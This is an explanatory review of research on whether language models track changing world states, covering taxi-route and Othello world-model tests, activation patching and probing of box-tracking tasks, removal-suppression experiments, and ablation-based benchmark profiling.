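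The long lists are a weaker test of tracking than the turn-by-turn version, because a model can add numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but had the models multiply small grids of numbers, where order matters. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two grids. Since each multiplication involves several smaller calculations, this failure doesn't show that order was the difficulty.

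In a similar experiment with boxes, the text could state the correct contents of every box after each operation except the last, so that the model had only one update to make. If it still failed, the cause would have to be the final operation or the way it wrote its answer. If it succeeded on this version but failed on the ordinary one, it could evidently interpret and apply single operations but had difficulty carrying the results forward.

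## Testing for a consistent world state from outputs alone: taxi routes

A less demanding test still produces an average score, which can hide errors that a system with a consistent picture of the situation would not make. A stricter behavioural test checks for behaviour that any system with the right world state must show. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised two such tests and tried them on models they had trained to give taxi directions in Manhattan.

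### Good directions and an impossible map

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but doesn't name the intersections on the way, so the model has to infer the taxi's position from its moves. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks around the city.

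All three models did very well on the usual measures. Each model's top-ranked turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

The researchers then collected directions for 6,400 random trips from each model and used a program to draw the map they implied. The program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes can't explain the model's map.

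They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

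When the replacement was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the random-walk model's figure in the last column fell to 51%.

### The result from automata theory

A *finite automaton* is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. A street map is one, and so is a set of boxes with a limited number of objects. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that in the smallest automaton that fits such a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. So if two histories lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other. Researchers can therefore test for states by looking only at outputs.

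It may take a long continuation to tell two states apart. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in over 99% of states, because the columns are rarely full.

They also prove that a model which accepted exactly the legal next turns after every possible history would have recovered the map, meaning that its outputs would match the map completely. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* cites the taxi study as evidence that perfect prediction doesn't imply a perfect internal model. But the taxi models' predictions were only nearly perfect, and small errors can add up over a long route.

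### The two tests on three boxes

The following example is invented. Box 1 starts with the key, Box 2 with the cup, and Box 3 is empty.

| History | Operations | Final contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3. | Coin in 1, cup in 2, key in 3 |
| B | Put the coin into Box 3. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3. Move the coin from Box 3 to Box 1. | Coin in 1, cup in 2, key in 3 |
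| C | Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the key from Box 2. | Coin in 1, cup in 2, Box 3 empty |

Suppose continuations can only move or remove objects, and an operation is legal only if the object is in the box it is taken from.

The *compression* test compares A with B, which end in the same state and must therefore allow the same continuations, such as "Move the key from Box 3 to Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 1." A researcher samples continuations from the model after A and checks whether the model also accepts them after B. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. They sample 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the pair fails if the model rejects any of them after B.

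The *distinction* test compares A with C, which differ only in the key. "Remove the key from Box 3" is legal after A but not after C, and so is moving the key from Box 3 to either of the other boxes. Let T be the set of continuations that are legal after A but become illegal after C only at their last step. Let M be the corresponding set for the model, with "accepted" in place of "legal". The test has two measures:

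recall = |T ∩ (accepted after A but not after C)| / |T|

precision = |M ∩ (legal after A but not after C)| / |M|

Recall is the share of the real differences (T) that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences (M) that are real. If we count only single operations, T has three members. Suppose the model gets two of them right but accepts moving the key to Box 2 after both histories, so its recall is 2/3. Suppose it also wrongly rejects two operations after C only: removing the cup from Box 2 and moving the coin to Box 3. M then has four members, two of which are real differences, so precision is 2/4.

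For A and B there are no real differences, so recall is undefined. The pair's compression score is its precision, which counts as 1 if M is empty and is 0 otherwise. A researcher needs both tests because a model that allowed the same continuations after every history would pass the compression test but have zero recall on the distinction test.

### How the taxi models scored

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
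|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but often treats one state as if it were two. The average did not show this because the disagreements appear late in the continuations. The same model scores 100% on compression when the continuations are a single turn long.

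A score of 0.50 is less bad than it sounds, because rare disagreements are enough to produce it. If each of the 30 sampled continuations has the same chance d of revealing a disagreement, a pair passes with probability (1 − d)³⁰, which is 0.50 when d is about 2.3%. The score also depends heavily on the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no threshold makes the model's map coherent, but at 0.01% it comes fairly close.

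The low scores of the models trained on shortest routes are also hard to interpret. Their training data included no taxis turning away from their destinations, so these models might give such a turn a probability below 1% even if they had learned that the street exists. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the random-walk model, because its training data included all sorts of turns.

A model can do well on both tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on artificial games. The two have similar next-move accuracy, but the championship model scores 0.00 on compression and the artificial-game model scores 0.98. They also differ under forced detours, in which random legal moves replace 10% of a model's moves. The championship model then completes only 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the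 artificial-game model.

### A faithful map that the model sometimes misreads

A failure on these tests doesn't necessarily mean the state is missing. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues had already used a probe to recover the taxi's current intersection from the activations 99% of the time, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Beckmann and colleagues therefore changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model made the correct final turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

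The researchers then looked at 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, both histories encoded the same, correct intersection, so the model had represented the two routes as leading to the same place. The errors came during the continuations, when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. Such situations are rare in training, and in them the signal for the current position weakens and the model can confuse one intersection with another. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the histories still encoded the right intersection almost every time.

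To test their explanation causally, they strengthened the correct position signal after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a detour test rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, but many failures remain, so either the intervention was imperfect or something else also causes errors.

Their results don't show that the other taxi models are better than their test scores indicate. From the activations of the model trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read off only 12.7% of the intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model. This is consistent with the shortest-routes model's poor test scores.

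Part of the disagreement is about what a world model is. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map in terms of a model's outputs, and the random-walk model fails by that definition. But the map reconstructed from its routes reflects both what the model has learned about the streets and its mistakes about where the taxi is, so it does not directly show the model's internal map.

The compression score isn't a reliable guide to practical performance either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper models do much better on the taxi task. Beckmann and colleagues tested a deep, narrow model of this kind. It succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, but its compression score was 0.52, the same as the original model's.

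### What a model learns from a few new examples

Both tests use a model without further training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead trained models briefly on a new task and examined how they generalised to new cases. In the boxes example, this would mean training a model to give an arbitrary answer after history A, then checking whether it gives the same answer after history B.

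They first trained a model to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search instead produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

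An orbit may not reveal the mass of a light planet, since a heavier one would follow almost the same path. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the model two known forces from each system, so that only distance mattered within a system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the model still didn't recover the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the reason for the failure as an open question.

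For systems with a limited number of states, Vafa and colleagues turned the idea into two measures. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

They rescaled both so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not made it treat the board as the state. The trained model tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal next moves.

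Yet the training had taught it something about the board. When the researchers trained both networks to predict which colour had more pieces, the one that had learned Othello reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. So a model can score low on these measures and still have learned something useful about the state.

### Language models

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also ran the compression and distinction tests on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. In that test, the model read two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and judged whether a further statement could be true. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40, though their own results give Qwen 1.5 110B a score of 0.53.

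Harsh scoring doesn't explain GPT-4's result, because the researchers tried only five statements per pair. If all the statements were equally difficult, GPT-4 must have contradicted itself on about 27% of them. However, some of the errors may come from misunderstanding the question, since judging whether a statement is still possible is a different task from solving a finished puzzle.

The 2025 paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The predictions were mostly poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that can use Newton's law might not have recognised that it applied.

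Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to language models. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* evaluates models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on sequences that follow known rules. It compares how often each action follows a given recent history with how often it should. This test is more demanding than checking whether an action is legal, but it still covers only the next step. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* suggests that models might have internal states that group equivalent histories together. For example, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s requires only two states, odd and even.

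*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language models will generally respond differently to two histories that imply the same state, because the texts differ in order, length or formatting. This is a problem for the compression test. After history B, for example, a model might be more likely to mention the coin because the last sentence did. Another problem is that almost any sentence can follow any other in ordinary text, so there is no clear equivalent of an illegal turn. A better test would be to ask the same questions about the boxes after both histories and compare the answers.

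If a model passed both tests, its outputs would be consistent with one set of states, at least for the histories and continuations the researchers sampled. The researchers still wouldn't know how or where the model computed those states. In the three-box example, a model could pass by using the last-mention rule that also solves the basic boxes task. If the key is alone in Box 1, a compression pair of "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3" and "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3" would expose that rule.

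## What happens inside models that solve the boxes task

If a model is open, researchers can study how it arrives at its answers by reading and changing its activations while it works on an item. Most of this research is about binding, which means linking an object to its place, in items where nothing moves afterwards. For example, "The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the ___" requires no tracking. But a model that tracks changes still has to work out where each object started, so binding is a natural place to begin.

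### Markers that link an object to its place

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about, for example, Alice living in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They proposed that a model attaches one marker to both "Alice" and "France", and a different marker to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's marker. In the simplest version of this idea, the marker is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model adds to the activations for the word:

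activations for country a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. Averaged over many texts, f(a) is about the same for first and second pairs, so subtracting the first-pair average from the second-pair average leaves b(2) − b(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second, which should swap the two markers.

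As predicted, the swap made LLaMA 30B nearly always give the other person's answer. Its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the markers on the names, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The markers also seem fairly general. In a version with three people, markers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own markers and 31% for random vectors. But Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task that the model solves another way, so not all binding works like this.

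### Activation patching on one example

*Activation patching* means replacing part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input, to see whether the output changes. The two texts below are invented.

> First text: The lamp is in Box X, the ring is in Box Y, the shoe is in Box Z. Box X contains the ___
>
> Second text: The coin is in Box Z, the spoon is in Box X, the candle is in Box Y. Box Y contains the ___

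The right answers are "lamp" and "candle". A researcher runs the model on the second text and saves the activity of one component at the last word. The researcher then runs the model on the first text, puts the saved activity in the same place, and looks at the answer.

| What the component carries | Answer to the first text after patching |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Lamp |
| The object itself | Candle |
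| The label of the box in question (Y) | Ring |
| The object's place in the list (third) | Shoe |

"Shoe" is the most informative answer because it is wrong for both texts. We would not expect a model to give it unless the patched activity represented something like "the third object".

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this on Llama 7B, with seven boxes and no operations. It identified 72 attention heads, the components that move information between words. With all other heads disabled, the model still scored 66%, the same as with every head active. Guessing would give 14%. Most heads in the two middle groups passed on the position of the right object, and a final group used that position to fetch the object.

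Llama 7B's 66% is well below the 98% it scored in Kim and colleagues' version of the task on boxes that nothing had happened to. In that version, the description read "Box F contains the apple", so a model could find the matching words and copy what came next. Prakash and colleagues put the object first, as in "The apple is in Box F", to prevent this. The two versions differ in other ways too, but the lower score suggests that some of the 98% came from matching text rather than binding. Text matching may also explain why FLoat, the version of Llama 7B trained on arithmetic, did worse than Llama 7B on the untouched boxes in Kim and colleagues' version but better in Prakash and colleagues' version, where it scored 82%.

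Prakash and colleagues then looked for the source of FLoat's advantage. They gave both models the same item and copied activity from FLoat into Llama 7B. When they copied the output of the heads that fetch the object, Llama 7B did as well as FLoat. They concluded that arithmetic training had improved the existing procedure instead of creating a new one.

This is one of the few experiments that directly test why one model outscores another. The result for the fetching heads is weaker than it looks, because those heads carry the object itself, so copying their output comes close to copying FLoat's answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised Llama 7B's score substantially, which is more informative. The 2024 paper's description of the fetching heads may also be too simple. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*,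 had AI systems analyse the same heads, and several of the heads did not consistently behave as the 2024 paper describes.

### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the order of these steps in a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, which is the right answer. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is now the first drink, tea.

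The researchers patched activity from the second story into the first, at the last token before the answer. When they patched any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea". So in the middle layers the activity identifies a drink by its place in the story, and it encodes the drink itself only in later layers. The pattern held over 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly before patching.

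This mechanism is called a look-back. While reading the story, the model stores a marker next to the drink. When it reaches the question, it puts a matching marker at the end of the text and uses attention to find the stored one. A model that reads from left to right processes the story before the question, so it makes sense to label information first and retrieve it later.

Position becomes less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on texts that linked pairs such as people and foods, or objects and boxes. They patched a marker for a particular position into each model and recorded which item the model named. With 20 groups of linked words, the marker controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the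 marked position.

Two other signals make up for this. In the text "Ann loves pie", a question about Ann can lead the model to the group that contains "Ann", whatever its position. The model can also use a pointer directly to the answer, "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that combines all three signals and compared its predictions with one model's answer probabilities. The formula scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

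This matters for the boxes task because an item with twelve operations has nineteen clauses that link objects to boxes, about as many as in the lists where position became unreliable. Models could therefore be less accurate on longer items partly because they retrieve the wrong clause, even if they handle each change correctly. To separate these two sources of error, researchers could keep the length of the text fixed and vary only how many operations affect the queried box.

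### Updating while reading, or gathering at the end

None of these binding studies included a change of state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* added operations that change the boxes' contents, and looked for the mechanism in Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Three rival accounts describe how a model could arrive at the contents of a box.

1. It updates the contents of every box as it reads, so that the answer is ready before the question.
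2. It waits for the question, then works through the changes to that box in order, with earlier changes in earlier layers and later changes in later ones.
3. It waits for the question, then gathers all the relevant facts about that box at once.

The researchers tested the first account with linear probes on the activations at the last word of the item, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each object. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, Box 1 in this example. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set stayed below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 0.12. The second set reached almost 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that models don't keep a running record of all the boxes.

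The contrast is smaller than it looks from these figures. An object can be in only one of the seven boxes, so a classifier that always answers "not in this box" would be right roughly 85% of the time. The probe's success at finding the objects that are in the box is a better measure. It detected 63% of them, and 57% of the objects it placed in the box were actually there. If it had picked mentioned objects at random, that second figure would have been about 15% at most. The last word therefore carries information about the queried box, but the probe recovers it imperfectly.

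Accuracy was even more misleading in another test from the same study. The researchers probed the box number in each operation to see whether the model had worked out that box's contents by that point. For CodeLlama-13B, the probes were 88% accurate on mentioned objects, but they detected only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted to be in a box were there.

The score for all the boxes provides no evidence that the model keeps track of any box other than the queried one. Someone who knew only the contents of the queried box and guessed the rest would score about 0.27.

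To test the second account, the researchers trained probes to read what the queried box had contained before each change to its contents. If the model worked through the changes in order, the older contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, the old and final contents became readable at around the same layers, and the probes were less accurate on the old ones. Both results would be expected if the probes were picking up the final contents, which usually overlap with the old ones. Llama-3.1-70B again gave similar results.

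That leaves the third account, in which the model gathers facts in parallel. Whether this deserves to be called tracking is a separate dispute.

Adding an object works much like binding. For "Put the watch into Box 1", CodeLlama-13B passes on the watch's position through the same part of its activations that it uses for an object in the opening description. The heads that first link the object to the box are mostly different in the two cases, but the model still worked fairly well when the researchers exchanged one set for the other.

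This describes how the model finds one correct object, which is less than a full answer. When a box held both an original object and an added one, CodeLlama-13B usually named only one of them, and it got the complete contents right only about 19% of the time. Its first word was right 91% of the time, and the researchers traced the mechanism from that word. Gemma-2-2B got the complete contents right 1% of the time. In 15% of cases it answered "key", apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase.

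### A removal that applies to every box

A model can easily gather facts at the end if every operation adds something. Removals are harder because the model must avoid naming an object that the text has just mentioned. Patching is poorly suited to studying removals because their effect is the absence of an answer.

The researchers compared how highly a model ranked an object as its next word in texts with and without a sentence removing that object, either from the queried box or from another one. In CodeLlama-13B, the removed object fell in the ranking relative to other objects even when the sentence named a different box. It fell further when the sentence named the queried box, so the model does take some account of which box is named.

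Code training doesn't seem to be the cause. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which the study classifies as having no code pretraining, showed the effect, though Llama 2 7B did not.

The original boxes task could not have revealed this, because each object occurs only once. If someone takes the only apple out of Box 1, a model that rules out "apple" for every box gives the same answer as one that rules it out only for Box 1.

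The researchers next looked for a signal in the activations that would make the model suppress the object. They trained probes to distinguish whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. In a removal sentence, the probes could make this distinction at both the object word and the box number, but did somewhat better at the box number.

To find out whether the model uses the mark, the researchers turned to *erasure*, which changes the activations so that the probe can no longer read it. In the simplest case, where the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, erasure turns the activations h into

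h′ = h − (h · w)w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model relies on the mark, it should now name the removed object again; otherwise, its answer should stay the same.

When the mark was erased at the object, in one of the early layers, the model named the removed object again and still named the other objects in the box. Erasing the mark at the box number had no effect, even in many layers at once, and neither did pushing the activations there the opposite way. The model therefore did not use the mark at the place where it could best be read, which is why a successful probe alone is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answer.

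Word order helps explain why the suppression isn't limited to one box. These models process text from left to right, and in "Remove the apple from Box 1", the word "apple" comes before the box number. The activations at "apple" can therefore mark the apple as being removed, but can't specify which box it is removed from. Changing the sentence to "From Box 1, remove the apple" would test this explanation. If the model then limited the removal to Box 1, word order would be part of the problem.

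### Three tests that follow from the mechanism

If models apply removal everywhere, they should fail on items where the box matters. The researchers wrote 300 sentences for each of three such situations and gave them to the two larger models. The table shows how often each model left out the object, and how often erasing the mark restored it in those cases.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B left it out | Erasure restored it | Llama-3.1-70B left it out | Erasure restored it |
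|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The test with two pills gives the clearest evidence. Its text specifies which pill to remove, so it doesn't rest on a false assumption as the hat item does.

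Some of these omissions probably had other causes, since CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects even when nothing has been removed. Based on the erasure results, the mark appears to cause 73% of CodeLlama-13B's omissions in the pill test, or about 41% of all the sentences. For Llama-3.1-70B, it appears to cause omissions in about 20% of all the sentences. These estimates may be slightly too high, because the researchers report the layer where erasure worked best.

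The larger model does better on all three tests, but the improvement is uneven. It almost never fails when the text puts an object back, and the 50% repair rate there means little because it is based on only about three sentences. It still loses track of the second pill more than a quarter of the time.

This unevenness resembles the effect of the last-mention rule. A model that followed the rule strictly would get every peach item right, because the last sentence about the peach puts it back. It would fail every hat and pill item, where the last sentence about the object is the removal, by wrongly leaving the object out. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't follow the rule strictly, since it gets most of the pill items right. But its errors are the kind the rule would produce, and the mark on the object could be how the model applies it. CodeLlama-13B often fails even on the peach items, so it seems to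 have trouble with the order of the operations as well. Erasure restored the peach only 24% of the time. The study suggests this is because the model still has to put the removal and the return in the right order.

Kim and Schuster wanted to know whether high scores reflect tracking or better interpretation of sentences, and these results show that the two can be hard to separate even inside a model. A model that loses the second pill has in effect treated "Remove the pill from Box 0" as "Remove the pill". This could be a failure of compositional interpretation, because the model didn't combine "from Box 0" with the rest of the sentence, but it could equally be that the model understood the sentence and updated the wrong box. The peach items are easier to classify, because a model that handles both sentences correctly on their own but ignores their order has a problem with updating.

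Either way, the original test overstates what the models can do. On the original items, a model can misapply every removal in the same way without losing marks, so multiplying the chance of interpreting an operation by the chance of updating correctly doesn't capture the overstatement.

### Models that do compute intermediate states

Other models do combine changes step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas studied this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), using permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of things). According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, their fine-tuned toy models combined the permutations across layers.

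The tasks differ in a way that could explain the different results. Suppose three cards are in a row and someone swaps the first with the second, then the second with the third. The instructions give only positions, so a model has to combine the two swaps to find out where the ace ends up. Two successive rearrangements always amount to a single rearrangement, so a model could do this efficiently by combining neighbouring swaps in one layer, combining the results in the next, and so on.

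A sentence such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the apple and gives its new place, so the model does not have to work out what any box held along the way. The boxes study also suggests this explanation for the difference, saying that naming objects gives models less incentive to represent the changes one after another.

The shell games support this. They contain no cue that names the cup with the ball, and Ye and colleagues' model did seem to combine the swaps across its layers. But that model, like the ones trained on permutations, was trained on its task, while the boxes models were not trained on theirs. The difference could therefore come from the training as much as from the task.

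The MoveContents variant, where some operations don't name the objects they move, could help show whether models can compute intermediate states. Researchers could repeat the probing experiments on these items with a model that had no special training. If the old contents of the box became readable before the final layers, the model would be able to compute these states but would not need to on the basic items.

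### How far the findings reach

In Li and colleagues' beaker study, a full decoder recovered much more than a linear probe, which suggests that a linear probe can fail even when the information is there. The boxes study did try probing at the other words of the question and at the full stop after the last operation, but "the" worked best.

The removal tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on probes. If CodeLlama-13B kept a correct record of every box and used it to answer, removing a pill from Box 0 would not affect its answer about Box 3. Its failures are good evidence that it doesn't keep and use such a record. The argument is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, which kept the second pill in its answer almost three-quarters of the time. It could have a partial record that competes with the mark.

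Another limitation is that the researchers did most of the internal analysis on bare text, without instructions or worked examples. Llama-3.1-70B does far worse on bare text than with two examples in the prompt, and the mechanism behind its low scores may differ from the one behind its high scores. When the prompt included examples, removed objects still fell in the ranking in most of the models, whichever box they were removed from. But in CodeLlama-13B, a removal from another box had more influence on bare text when that box was close to the queried one in the list, and this pattern largely disappeared with two examples.

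The question also always came last, so a model that reads from left to right couldn't single out the relevant box and follow it through the text. If the question came first, a model could update a single box as it read, which requires far less than keeping a record of all seven, but the study didn't test this.

Finally, the three models date from 2023 and 2024, and they answered without reasoning first. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the contents of the boxes after every operation, so each step requires only one update to the list it just wrote. The finding that Llama-3.1-70B gathers facts in parallel is therefore weak evidence of how a 2026 model solves a long item when it can write out its reasoning first.

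The three removal tests are easier to apply to other models than the probes are. They need only inputs and outputs, so researchers can run them on models whose activations are not public. A model that passed both the pill and the peach tests would not be relying on the last-mention rule or on a mark that does not depend on boxes or order.

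## Disabling one ability at a time and rescoring benchmarks

Tracing a mechanism such as the mark on removed objects takes many experiments on a single task. *Ablation* is a cruder method that covers many tests at once. Researchers disable part of a model and see which scores fall. Psychologists have long drawn similar inferences from brain injuries, and have argued at length about when they are sound.

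### What a brain injury can show

If a patient can no longer do task A after a brain injury but does task B as well as before, this is a *single dissociation*. The injury may have destroyed an ability that only A requires, or A may just be harder. For example, if both tasks use the same general ability, and A needs 70% of a healthy person's level while B needs 40%, an injury that leaves 60% makes A impossible without affecting B.

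A *double dissociation* adds a second patient, who fails at B but can still do A. One general ability can't explain both patients, because a level too low for B would also be too low for A. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof, which assumes that a single process drives both scores and that strengthening it never lowers either score. If one score is higher in the first condition and the other is higher in the second, the process would have to be both stronger and weaker in the first condition. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

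The proof excludes only explanations with a single process, so it doesn't show that each task has its own part of the brain. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can emerge in simulated neural networks that have no clearly separable components. For example, some distractions disrupt memory for words and others disrupt memory for positions, which psychologists often take as evidence of two memory stores. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced a double dissociation of this kind with a model that has no separate stores, by assuming that the tasks differ mainly in the features people encode. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* adds that a double dissociation may count against one theory without supporting its rival.

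Others defend the method for particular abilities. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, with a selective deficit in short-term memory and a correspondingly selective anatomical deficit. It concludes that the logic of subtraction works at least for short-term memory of speech sounds, but leaves open whether it works for more complex operations.

### How Benchmark Profiling works

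Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation to investigate what ten popular benchmarks measure. Their method has five steps.

1. They chose ten abilities, drawing on a theory of human intelligence. These include deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, contextual recall (finding details in a passage) and long-term knowledge recall.
2. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. One question for inductive reasoning gives the letters A, C, E and G and asks for the next.
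3. They trained a model briefly on one set of questions to calculate an importance score for each parameter, meaning each of the numbers that training adjusts. They then discarded the trained copy.
4. In the original model, they set the most important 1.024% of parameters in the feed-forward (MLP) layers to zero. Unlike attention heads, these layers process the activations at each word separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this means disabling about 58 million parameters.
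5. They ran the original model and the ten ablated versions on the benchmarks.

The importance score is

importance of θ = |(∂L/∂θ) × θ|

where θ is the parameter's value and L measures the model's error on the questions. The formula estimates how much the error would change if θ were zero.

The result for each ability and benchmark is an ability impact score:

impact = (original accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

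In a hypothetical benchmark with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. If ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 69%, the impact score is (80 − 69) / (80 − 25) = 0.20, meaning the model has lost a fifth of its advantage over guessing. A negative impact score means the ablated model did better than the original.

### Benchmarks that don't match their labels

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five of the benchmarks.

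| Benchmark | Content | Highest impact | Lowest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | Knowledge recall, 0.091; semantic relations, 0.087 | Temporal reasoning, 0.044 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 | Knowledge recall, −0.010 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 | Commonsense reasoning and semantic relations, both 0.026 |
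| HumanEval | Programming | Semantic relations, 0.328 | Deductive reasoning, 0.047 |
| MBPP | Programming | Inductive reasoning, 0.132 | Contextual recall and deductive reasoning, both 0.092 |

Kim, Shim and colleagues conclude that every benchmark draws on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. On GSM8K, quantitative reasoning ranks only joint sixth out of ten abilities. CommonsenseQA seems to depend on commonsense reasoning no more than on any other ability. Either the benchmarks or the ablations have misleading names, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

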